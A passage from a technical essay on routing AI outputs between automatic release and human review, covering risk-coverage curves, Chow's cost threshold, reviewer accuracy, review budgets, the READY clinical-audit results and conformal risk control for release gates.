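Franc and colleagues distinguish two problems an operator might want to solve. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers knows roughly what coverage it needs and wants the lowest selective risk at that coverage. An organisation that has promised its customers a maximum error rate wants the highest coverage that stays within that rate. The four verifiers perform very differently on these problems.

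| Verifier | Defects among the first eight released | Coverage at 15% risk or less | Coverage at 10% risk or less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Q | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| R | 2 | 30% | 30% |
| S | 2 | 70% | 60% |

S has the best AUROC, AURC and AUGRC of the four routers. But a team that releases eight outputs in ten would release twice as many defects with S as with P, because their curves cross between the seventh and eighth release. If selective risk is limited to 15%, Q is the best choice, although it sorts no better than chance. With a 10% limit, Q can't release anything and S is the best.

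Using only ten outputs exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real experiments. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains that a policy that is better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80% can have the better area and still miss more critical cases at 80%, and reports this pattern in one of its experiments. In a comparison from *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score was better over the whole curve, while the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the comparison supports reporting both figures but does not prove a reversal.

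Luo and colleagues trained a language model to improve AURC, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular risk level. They tested it on medical exam questions with a target of 75% accuracy among the answers it released. It reached 78.9%, but only by answering 3.0% of the questions. A model trained for calibration reached 81.0% on the questions used to set its threshold but 72.2% on new ones. A third model, trained only to answer correctly, could not reach 75% at any threshold.

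The second model's miss is less serious than it looks, because the model answered only about 18 of the 1,273 test questions (1.4%), and one more correct answer would have put it above 75%. The more useful finding is that a threshold that meets a target on one small sample may miss it on the next.

A stricter method requires an upper bound on the risk, not just the observed risk, to stay below the target. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied this method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They set the threshold on half of their test data and checked it on the other half, and the observed risk stayed below the target at every setting they tried.

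A low target for selective risk, however, requires a lot of data. At the 99.9% confidence level they used, a team testing a single threshold would need to see no defects in about 490 released outputs before it could claim a selective risk below 1.4%.

High coverage can also mean little if the target risk is close to the risk without rejection. Jürgens and colleagues could accept up to 87% of spectra at a target risk of 50%, counting an answer as correct if the right molecule was among the first 20 candidates. But the error rate without rejection was only about 52%, so the target required little improvement. When the first candidate had to be right, the software was wrong for most spectra, and the method could accept only a small share of them. Coverage at a target risk should therefore always be reported with the risk at full coverage.

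### Tied and coarse scores

A threshold can't separate outputs with the same score, so an operator can't necessarily choose every point on a smooth curve. In the running example, the four routes can be treated as levels of confidence, with pass the highest and human review the lowest. The AUROC is then a respectable 0.85, but only four thresholds release any outputs.

| Levels released | Coverage | Selective risk |
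|---|---:|---:|
| Pass | 80% | 1.0% |
| Pass and warn | 85% | 1.4% |
| Pass, warn and revise (without revising) | 90% | 2.8% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% |

If the limit is 1.2%, the operator has to either fall back to 80% coverage or release a random part of a tied group, which Franc and colleagues show can be the optimal policy. Releasing 235 of the 500 warned outputs at random and escalating the other 265 would give 82.4% coverage at 1.2% risk. Some organisations would find it hard to explain why two outputs with identical scores were treated differently.

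Language models often produce coarse scores when asked to state their confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence. It gave only eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To reach 98%, an operator would have to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

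Their remedy is to average over the probabilities the model assigned to each digit of its stated confidence. This produced at least 630 distinct values per dataset, and the operator could then reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%. It works only if the model's provider makes those probabilities available.

Coarse scores can also inflate the area. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, a counterpart to AURC in which higher is better. Many researchers join the curve's points with straight lines, which credits a method with operating points it doesn't have. One method asked the model the same question four times and used the agreement among its answers as the score. It ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683. A method with finely graded scores got 0.723 either way.

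Releasing tied outputs at random doesn't justify the straight lines. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system rejects everything, so the line climbs towards 100% from the accuracy of the most confident group. But releasing a random part of that group wouldn't change its expected accuracy. For AURC, *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles ties by averaging the risk over all possible orders within a tied group, which at least stops the result from depending on how the file was sorted.

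### What the curves leave out

Every curve so far treats escalated outputs as harmless. If reviewers miss a fifth of the defects they see, the router in the running example lets through another 50 defects, and total released harm rises from 1.2% of outputs to 1.7%. Escalating every output would still release 100 defects, or 1%, whereas the generalised risk curve shows zero. An operator who lowers coverage to reduce risk may therefore reduce it by much less than the curve shows, especially if a longer queue makes reviewers less careful.

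The curves also weight every defect equally. Routers A and B have identical curves, although B costs far more under the cost matrix. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that equal accuracy can hide differences in the cost of errors, and they find the same weakness in AURC.

Their alternative gives each question its own estimate of the harm an error would do. Language-model judges compare questions four at a time and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. The resulting score also penalises needless refusals and rewards refusing questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall (0.735 to 0.730), in part because it refused more of the questions it should have refused. The harm estimates come from the judges, so an organisation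 would need to substitute its own.

A risk-coverage curve can include outputs that carry warnings only if the team decides whether they count as released, and the team should label the curve with that choice. A single curve can't represent revision, because each revised output gets a new score. A team that revises outputs can draw one curve for first attempts and another for revised outputs, but neither shows how many of the defects revision introduced.

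## Where should the line between release and review be drawn?

A risk-coverage curve shows the operating points a router can reach. Choosing one also requires weighing the harm from a released defect against the effort of a review, and estimating how many reviews the organisation can do. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for this choice in 1957, for machines that read printed characters and could leave an uncertain character unnamed for another scan or a person to resolve. Chow analysed the rule further in a 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

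### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an output has probability q of being sound, a released defect costs L, and a review costs c. Releasing the output costs (1 − q) × L on average. Reviewing it costs c, if we assume for now that the reviewer always gets it right. Review is therefore cheaper when (1 − q) × L > c, which rearranges to:

q < 1 − c/L

The threshold is one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If a review costs 1 and a released defect costs 10, the threshold is 0.90. An output that scores 0.88 has a 12% chance of being defective, so releasing it costs 1.2 on average, more than a review, and it should go to a reviewer. The operating-margin answer, at 0.91, costs 0.9 on average to release, so it should be released. This rule lets some defects through because finding them would cost more than releasing them.

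A threshold of 0.90 therefore assumes a particular cost of review relative to an undetected error, and it would be wrong for many pipelines. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so the threshold is only 0.36 and moderators should see only the outputs that are probably wrong. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) makes the same conversion for tests that penalise language models for wrong answers. Stated thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to errors that cost 4 and 10 times as much as declining to answer.

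The threshold also differs from the error rate among released outputs. At a threshold of 0.90, an output that just meets the threshold has a 10% chance of being defective, but most released outputs score higher and so are less likely to be defective. Chow proved that the error rate among accepted cases can't exceed c/L, and it is usually well below that.

### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* accounts for the probability r that an output is still wrong after review. The expected cost of reviewing is then c + r × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − r − c/L. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the value in the original operating-margin example. If the threshold is zero or less, no output is worth reviewing.

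With this reviewer, the threshold can't exceed 0.95, however high the error cost, because above that point the output is more reliable than the reviewer. At an error cost of 50, the threshold is 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a perfect reviewer.

For a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the formula assumes that 5% of all reviewed outputs are wrong afterwards, including some that were sound when they arrived. A reviewer who misses 5% of defects but never spoils a sound output leaves far fewer errors, because most outputs near the threshold are sound. The threshold for that reviewer is about 0.895, almost the same as for a perfect one. An organisation should therefore measure missed defects and spoiled outputs separately. Both rates may also worsen as the queue grows, in which case r depends on the threshold it is used to set.

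### When some defects cost more than others

In the cost matrix used earlier, a serious defect is weighted as 50 reviews and a minor one as 2. Releasing an output with a 3% chance of a serious defect and no chance of a minor one has an expected loss of 1.5 reviews. That is more than the single review needed to check it, so it should go to a reviewer even though it is 97% likely to be sound. An output with only a 40% chance of a minor defect has an expected loss of 0.8 reviews and should be released. No single confidence threshold routes both outputs correctly. The router has to compare expected losses, which requires estimating how severe a defect would be as well as how likely it is.

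If the router has only one score, it can approximate this with separate thresholds for different types of output, such as 0.98 for financial figures and 0.50 for wording. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes replacing Chow's rule with a threshold for each class of data, but for a different reason. It shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

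Human review adds little when an output is very likely to be defective. Suppose the pipeline can withhold an output automatically, and that withholding a sound output costs 5 while withholding a defective one costs nothing. If q is the probability that the output is sound, withholding it costs 5q on average. A review that costs 1 then has the lowest average cost only when q is between 0.20 and 0.90.

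*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies policies with two thresholds like these. The software accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends those between the thresholds to people. Review is most valuable at a probability of 0.5 when the two kinds of error cost the same, and at 0.67 with the costs of 10 and 5 above.

### Spending a fixed number of reviews

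Many organisations know how many reviewers they have but not what a defect costs. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing a cost, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage leads to the same form of rule, a cut-off on expected loss. A limit on review capacity therefore implies how much a defect costs relative to a review. If the queue is full once the confidence threshold reaches 0.80, the organisation is acting as if a defect cost as much as five reviews, whether or not anyone would agree to that figure.

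When all defects are equally harmful and every review takes the same time, the best policy is to review the lowest-scoring outputs until the time runs out. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that this policy uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated. Calibration becomes necessary when some defects are more harmful than others, because the router then has to multiply each probability by a loss.

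The router should then rank cases by the expected saving from review, which is the loss avoided minus the cost of reviewing. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that this ranking makes the best use of a limited number of reviews. The invented example below assumes perfect reviewers and a review cost of 1.

| Output | Chance of a defect | Cost of that defect | Expected saving |
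|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft commentary | 60% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Footnote | 40% | 2 | −0.2 |
| Segment results | 30% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Operating margin | 9% | 50 | 3.5 |

With time for two reviews, a team that ranks by risk checks the commentary and the footnote and saves nothing overall, while a team that ranks by expected saving checks the operating margin and the segment results and saves 5.5. A third review would add only 0.2 to that saving, and a fourth would reduce it.

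The ranking puts the most valuable cases first, so each extra review adds less to total savings. This assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the value of reviewing another, but a review that exposes a fault shared by fifty outputs is worth more than its rank suggests.

Chow found the same pattern when all errors are equally serious. Removing one more defect takes about ten additional escalations at a threshold of 0.90 and about fifty at 0.98.

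In simulations by Muric and Minton, F1 reached about 0.93 when people reviewed the best 20% of cases, and further review brought progressively smaller gains. On the company's own system for matching records, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed and close to 0.99 with just under 5%. But they had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated F1 from the system's own probabilities, assuming that these were calibrated and that reviewers made no mistakes. The diminishing gains are believable, but the 0.985 figure is an unverified prediction.

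Reviews also differ in length, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows the limit to be set in reviewer-hours instead of cases. It then makes sense to rank cases by saving per hour, so a case that saves 2.0 with a six-minute review comes before one that saves 3.5 with a half-hour review.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also considers whether review can fix the problem. For example, a reviewer without the annual report can't tell that a margin comes from the wrong column. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by review value and ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure with a 20% review budget. Ranking by review value did better on another measure at every budget, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of errors people can fix.

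### How good do reviewers have to be?

Escalation improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases they receive. Let s be the share of outputs escalated, m the share of those that were correct before review, and a the share that are correct after it. The other outputs don't change, so overall accuracy changes by s × (a − m), which is positive only when a is greater than m.

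Review improves accuracy if reviewers are right more often than the model is on the escalated outputs. With a good router, the model's accuracy on those outputs is much lower than its overall accuracy. In the running example, 750 of the 1,000 escalated outputs are sound, so reviewers need to be right more than 75% of the time. If they were right 95% of the time, they would add 200 correct outputs, raising overall accuracy by two percentage points.

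With a more cautious router, reviewers must be more accurate for review to improve the results. If the router also escalated another 4,000 sound outputs, 95% of the queue would be sound on arrival. The same reviewers would then have five times the workload and produce no net improvement, because they would spoil one sound output for every defective one they repaired.

### The river-temperature study

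Yu and colleagues tested the cost rule on daily predictions of whether the Columbia River at The Dalles would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. Their router decided which predictions an expert should check. They set the cost of a missed hot day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction should therefore go to review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "hot" prediction if its chance is above 33%.

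They compared two ways of estimating that chance. The first used the classifier's plain confidence, as Chow proposed. The second used a separate model trained to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and how unusual the day's data were. The results below cover 1,208 days and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The last two rows are a calculated split of the daily cost.

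| | Plain confidence | Learned risk estimator |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC for ranking errors | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Days reviewed | 31.0% | 44.0% |
| Cost per day | 0.416 | 0.567 |
| From reviews | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| From remaining errors | 0.106 | 0.127 |

The learned estimator ranked errors better but cost 36% more. Most of the difference came from extra reviews, and these didn't even reduce the cost of the remaining errors. (One missed hot day adds 0.083 to the daily average, so the figures in the last row could depend on very few days.)

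AUROC measures how well cases are ordered across the whole list, but cost depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In the river study, the most important threshold was a 1% risk. The estimator was trained on only 1,195 days, about 98 of them with errors, so it had little evidence for distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. AUROC also weights a miss and a false alarm equally, although one costs 33 times as much as the other.

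The learned estimator had a lower cost than plain confidence on six of 12 other classifiers. It helped most with a classifier that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made overconfident, where it cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566. But recalibrating the confidence scores separately for "safe" and "hot" predictions worked about as well on average, so it is sensible to try that first.

The study's most useful comparison may be between two automatic policies that use no reviewers. Leaving every decision to the original classifier cost about 2.6 a day. Adjusting it to predict "hot" more readily, in line with the costs, reduced this to 0.596. The learned estimator improved on that by only 0.03, even with perfect experts checking 44% of days. An organisation should therefore compare escalation with the best automatic policy it could run, as well as with its current one.

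Yu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who make mistakes. Under the formula, the break-even reviewer accuracy was 93.05%. Without review, 92.7% of decisions were correct. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered this to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%, as the formula predicts.

However, break-even accuracy is a poor guide to cost. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time and the router allowed for this, accuracy fell to 84.2%. The daily cost was 1.563, still well below the original classifier's 2.6, because even poor reviewers caught some of the expensive misses. The adjusted classifier's daily cost was far lower, at 0.596.

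On ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station, but escalation based on confidence alone sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review. A safeguard that checked for unfamiliar data sent every day at every station to review. This policy had the lowest cost at eight stations, assuming reviewers made no errors and had unlimited time. A cost-based threshold gives little protection when the scores come from data unlike the data used to calibrate them.

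This study shows convincingly that a better AUROC doesn't guarantee a lower cost. However, its costs are illustrative and no real expert took part, so it doesn't establish what review would be worth on an actual river.

### Can a language model apply the rule itself?

Some pipelines have no separate router and leave the model to decide whether to act or escalate. This is risky with an untested model, because the implicit thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated for eight models ranged from about 53% to over 100%. They drew their cases from records of human decisions, including hotel bookings, loan applications and Wikipedia comments, and each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases.

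Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% is right if it costs eleven times as much. No cost ratio justifies a threshold above 100%. The prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs, so the models had no basis for applying the rule, but an organisation that picks one of these models also accepts the relative cost of errors that its threshold implies.

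DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averaging across types of case obscured much of the error. For example, GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on some types of case and 27 points too high on others.

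A constant bias provably shifts the threshold by the same amount, so if a model is overconfident by 5 points, an intended release threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.85. If an error costs 10 times as much as a review, each output wrongly released because of this bias costs, on average, about 0.25 times the price of a review more than reviewing it would. A bias of 20 points raises that excess to about 1.0 and affects about four times as many outputs if scores are evenly spread, so the total cost is sixteen times as high. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that small biases cost little because a wrong probability costs money only where it changes the action. Bias can also come from the labels used for calibration.

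The next experiment penalized an error four times as heavily as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice when the prompt included the accuracy figure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
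| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B little unless the model could also reason about them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the combination near-optimal, but that seems too strong. The better model still chose wrongly about one time in eight, on a task that amounts to checking whether a number in the prompt is below 75%.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers was much more effective. These answers take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With the original wording of the costs, the fine-tuned model made the right choice in every test, including on film-preference cases left out of training.

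But the prompt had given the fine-tuned model the accuracy figure it needed. Without that figure, the model was right about 84% of the time across all cost ratios, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error counted four times as much as an escalation. Its arithmetic was still correct, but the accuracy figure it used was made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the threshold, which a line of code can do, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

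Other experiments support keeping the threshold outside the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. A high escalation rate is therefore not evidence that a model is following its threshold.

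*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ten models hardly changed how often they declined to answer as the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 to 100. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, using code afterwards to apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence improved all ten scores. But every score stayed below zero, the score for answering nothing, because the models were too overconfident for the threshold to work. Newer models may follow stated penalties better, but they would still need sound estimates of their own accuracy.

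Recalibrating the scores helps, but the correction may not carry over to other data. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the external threshold did worse at 0.75 than the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" instruction.

An organisation can measure what each threshold would have cost on its own outputs instead of relying entirely on the formula. *LLM Performance Predictors* does this for content moderation. It calculates the cost of reviews by multiplying the time they take by the reviewers' hourly pay, picks the threshold with the lowest measured cost, and fixes it before testing on new data. The method doesn't need calibrated scores, but it needs correct labels for outputs on both sides of the threshold, including those the router would normally release without review.

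## How much review does a reliability target require?

An organisation that can't put a price on a released defect can instead set a target, such as 98% of outputs being correct when they leave the pipeline, and ask for the least review that meets it. An output leaves the pipeline correct if the router releases it and it is sound, or if the router escalates it and the reviewer resolves it correctly. This gives an identity:

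system reliability = coverage × success rate of released outputs + (1 − coverage) × reviewer effectiveness

Reviewer effectiveness is the probability that the review path resolves an escalated case correctly. The table applies the identity to the running example, treating the four routes as confidence levels and assuming no revision and reviewers who are right 95% of the time.

| Routes released | Outputs reviewed | Success rate of released outputs | System reliability |
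|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Pass, warn and revise | 10% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Pass and warn | 15% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Pass | 20% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| None | 100% | – | 95.0% |

An organisation with a 98% reliability target has to review 15% of outputs. None of the five policies reaches 99%, and reviewing every output is no better than reviewing none.

### The ceiling set by reviewers

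System reliability is a weighted average of the rates at which passed and reviewed outputs are sound, so it can't exceed the higher rate. In the running example, reviewing the passed outputs as well would lower reliability from 98.2% to 95%, because 99% of passed outputs are sound without review, compared with 95% of outputs after review.

On harder tasks, even the outputs a model is most confident about may be less reliable than a reviewer's decisions. Reviewing more outputs then always improves reliability, but can't raise it above the reviewers' own. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, hiring more of them won't meet a 92% target.

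Even measured reviewer effectiveness is approximate, because a router that escalates only a few cases tends to escalate the hardest ones.

### Sixteen systems on clinical audits

*READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, applies the identity to clinical audits. Each of its 750 cases pairs a patient's record with a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and states its confidence in its verdict. The verdict can be yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and it counts as correct if it matches the reference verdict. An "indeterminate" verdict can therefore be correct, and it doesn't by itself send the case to a person.

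The researchers ran sixteen systems on all 750 cases. They used a random half of the cases to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. They assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the escalated cases correctly, but no clinician reviewed those cases.

Without review, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a 76% reliability target, Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC was 0.68, versus 0.60 for GPT-5.4).

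The identity reproduces Sonnet 5's result. Sonnet 5 released 264 of the 375 test cases, and the published figures imply that about 221 of those were correct, or 83.7%. Its reliability was therefore 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6%. GPT-5.4 released fewer cases, got about 78% of them right, and reached 82.8% reliability. Both results are well above 76%, mainly because the researchers aimed higher when they chose the thresholds.

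Better confidence ranking did not always reduce review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen had no usable threshold near the target, so the one applied gave 87.4% reliability. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which used only five confidence values in the whole study, could meet the target only if every case went to human review.

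A cruder policy, which escalated every "indeterminate" verdict and applied a confidence threshold to the rest, did about as well as confidence alone. Averaged over all systems and targets, it sent 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. Indeterminate verdicts were correct only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no verdicts, so escalating them all wasted fewer reviews than the researchers had expected. When some types of output are known to fail more often, a router should use the output type as well as the confidence score.

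### Choosing a threshold and testing it

Suppose a team tries thirty thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one that needs the least review while still reaching 76%. Its result is probably partly luck, since a threshold that happened to do well on those cases was more likely to be chosen. *READY or Not* therefore fixes the threshold before anyone looks at the second half of the cases.

The test on the second half also allows for sampling error. It replaces the success rate of released cases with a lower confidence bound, which would exceed the true rate in at most 5% of samples. The policy qualifies only if the identity still gives a system reliability of at least 76%. For Sonnet 5, the bound is about 79.5%, which gives a system reliability of 82.6%, so the policy qualifies easily.

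GLM-5.2 had the lowest review rate at this target, 10.9%, but did not qualify. Its threshold gave a reliability of at least 81% on the first half of the cases. On the second half, reliability was 76.2%, just above the target. The model released 334 of those cases and got about 249 right, or 74.6%, but the lower bound on that rate is about 70%. Using that bound in the identity gives a reliability of 72.5%, which is below the target. Perfect reviewers could have raised this to only about 73.6%, because they would have seen just 41 cases.

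GLM-5.2's drop of almost five points between the two halves shows why a safety margin is useful. The policy with the least review that reaches 76% on one sample will often deliver about 76%, or slightly less, on another. Its lower bound will be two to four points below that, so the policy fails. The thresholds were therefore set to reach five points above the target on the first half, which covers most of that shortfall. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of policies qualified with the margin and 46% without it.

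The margin increases the number of reviews. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to qualify, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%. The 95% also includes policies that automate nothing because they send every case to a person, like Gemini-3.1-Pro's. More test cases would reduce the need for a margin. With ten times as many, the gap between the estimate and its lower bound would shrink to about a third of its current size, or roughly one point.

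The margin also affects the study's results at high targets. Scale AI's *Introducing READY*, a summary of the research, says that a target of about 85% leads to full human review for every system, while the paper puts the review rate above 90% for every system. But a policy for an 85% target had to reach 90% on the first half of the cases, which is the maximum possible with the assumed reviewers. With a larger sample and a smaller margin, some systems might reach 85% with noticeably less review.

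A team that adjusts its threshold after seeing the test results needs new cases for the next test. It also needs new cases if it tests many systems and picks the cheapest one that qualifies, because the 95% confidence applies to each system separately, not to the one picked. Related cases provide less evidence than independent ones. If forty answers come from the same annual report, one misread table could make them all wrong, so the team should calculate the bound from the number of reports.

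### How much rests on the assumed reviewers

The next table shows what happens when the procedure is repeated with other values for reviewer effectiveness. The figures for the two systems are review rates at the 76% target, and the last column averages over all systems and targets.

| Assumed reviewer effectiveness | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | All policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
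| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between the two systems is 27 points if reviewers are right 80% of the time and less than two if they are perfect. The reported gap of 9.6 points therefore depends heavily on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured. Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

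Reporting the minimum reviewer effectiveness at which a chosen policy would still meet the reliability target is more useful than reporting an assumed value. This minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy, 80.5% for GPT-5.4's and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna's. A clinic could use Sonnet 5's policy without knowing precisely how good its clinicians are, but it would have to measure their performance carefully before relying on GPT-5.6-Luna's.

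The requirement also explains why GPT-5.6-Luna qualified at an assumed reviewer effectiveness of 80% or 90%, but not 85%. At 80%, the procedure selected a stricter threshold that sent 56.0% of cases to review. At 85%, it selected a looser one that sent 41.6% to review. That threshold requires reviewers to be right 89% of the time, more than the assumed 85%.

The amount of review required depends on the definition of success nearly as much as on the reviewers. In about 22% of runs, the agent made a serious error in reaching its verdict, though some of those verdicts were correct. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Under this definition, Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review to meet the 76% target, and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%. Scale AI stresses that a result for one workflow does not transfer to another, and these figures suggest that it may not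 transfer to another definition of success either.

### Conformal risk control

The procedure above chooses a threshold and then checks it on new cases. Conformal risk control instead corrects for sampling error when choosing the threshold. For a release gate, it works as follows.

1. Collect n outputs with their confidence scores and label each one as sound or defective. These form the calibration set.
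2. Choose a maximum risk, α.
3. At each candidate threshold, count the defective outputs that the gate would release, k.
4. Keep the thresholds at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than α.
5. Use the lowest threshold that remains. If none remains, release nothing.

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the next output, which the formula counts as a released defect because its outcome is still unknown. The method picks a setting whose average loss over all n + 1 cases is certain to stay within the limit (Angelopoulos, 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*).

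Suppose the limit is 1.2% and the calibration set has 1,000 outputs. The gate can then use the lowest threshold that releases no more than 11 defects, because 12 / 1,001 is just under 1.2%. With fewer than 83 outputs, the fraction is above 1.2% even if no defects are released, so no threshold qualifies. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the same minimum as a condition of its theorem.

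The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn, so a particular threshold can have a higher risk than α. In this example, if the scores have no ties, about 46% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true risk exceeds 1.2%, usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. An organisation that calibrates once and then promises a customer "no more than 1.2%" would be claiming too much.

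The 1.2% also limits generalised risk, not selective risk, because the proof requires a loss that never increases when the threshold rises. Generalised risk meets this condition, since a stricter gate can never release more defects. Selective risk can increase under a stricter gate, as it did in the earlier list of ten outputs, where it rose from 12.5% to 25%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

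One remedy, described in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the gate send many more outputs to review.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) uses a different procedure to limit selective risk directly. The procedure calculates an upper bound on the risk at the strictest threshold, moves to the next strictest if the bound is within the limit, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, it goes wrong only if the first unsafe threshold it reaches passes its test. This happens with probability at most δ, which the organisation chooses. The risk limit therefore holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets instead of on average, which is closer to what a customer would understand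 by a guarantee.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. The simplest bound in the paper adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) to the observed risk, where m is the number of released outputs. With δ at 5% and a limit of 1.4%, the gate would need to release about 9,400 calibration outputs with no defects. The exact binomial bound, used in the clinical study, would need about 213. The strictest threshold releases the fewest outputs, so the list of candidate thresholds also has to start at one that releases enough to pass.

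### Exchangeability and drift

All of these guarantees depend on future outputs resembling the calibration set. Conformal risk control specifically requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration outputs and the next output is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same stream meet this condition, but outputs from the review queue generally don't, because the router selected them for their low scores.

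A new model, a change to the prompt or a new type of customer can break exchangeability. If prevalence doubled, as in the earlier example, the risk of a gate calibrated to 1.2% would rise to about 2.4%. The formula uses only the old labels, so it would not reveal the change. An organisation has to keep labelling new outputs to detect it.

### A release gate for legal answers

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's Labour Act. Several AI agents debate the law's meaning, and a gate decides which of their claims can go into the answer. Each claim gets a trust score based on whether the passages it cites exist, whether it quotes them word for word, how they were retrieved, and the agent's confidence. A legal reviewer labelled claims from a held-out set of questions as faithful to the cited law or not,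 and conformal risk control used those labels to set the gate's threshold.

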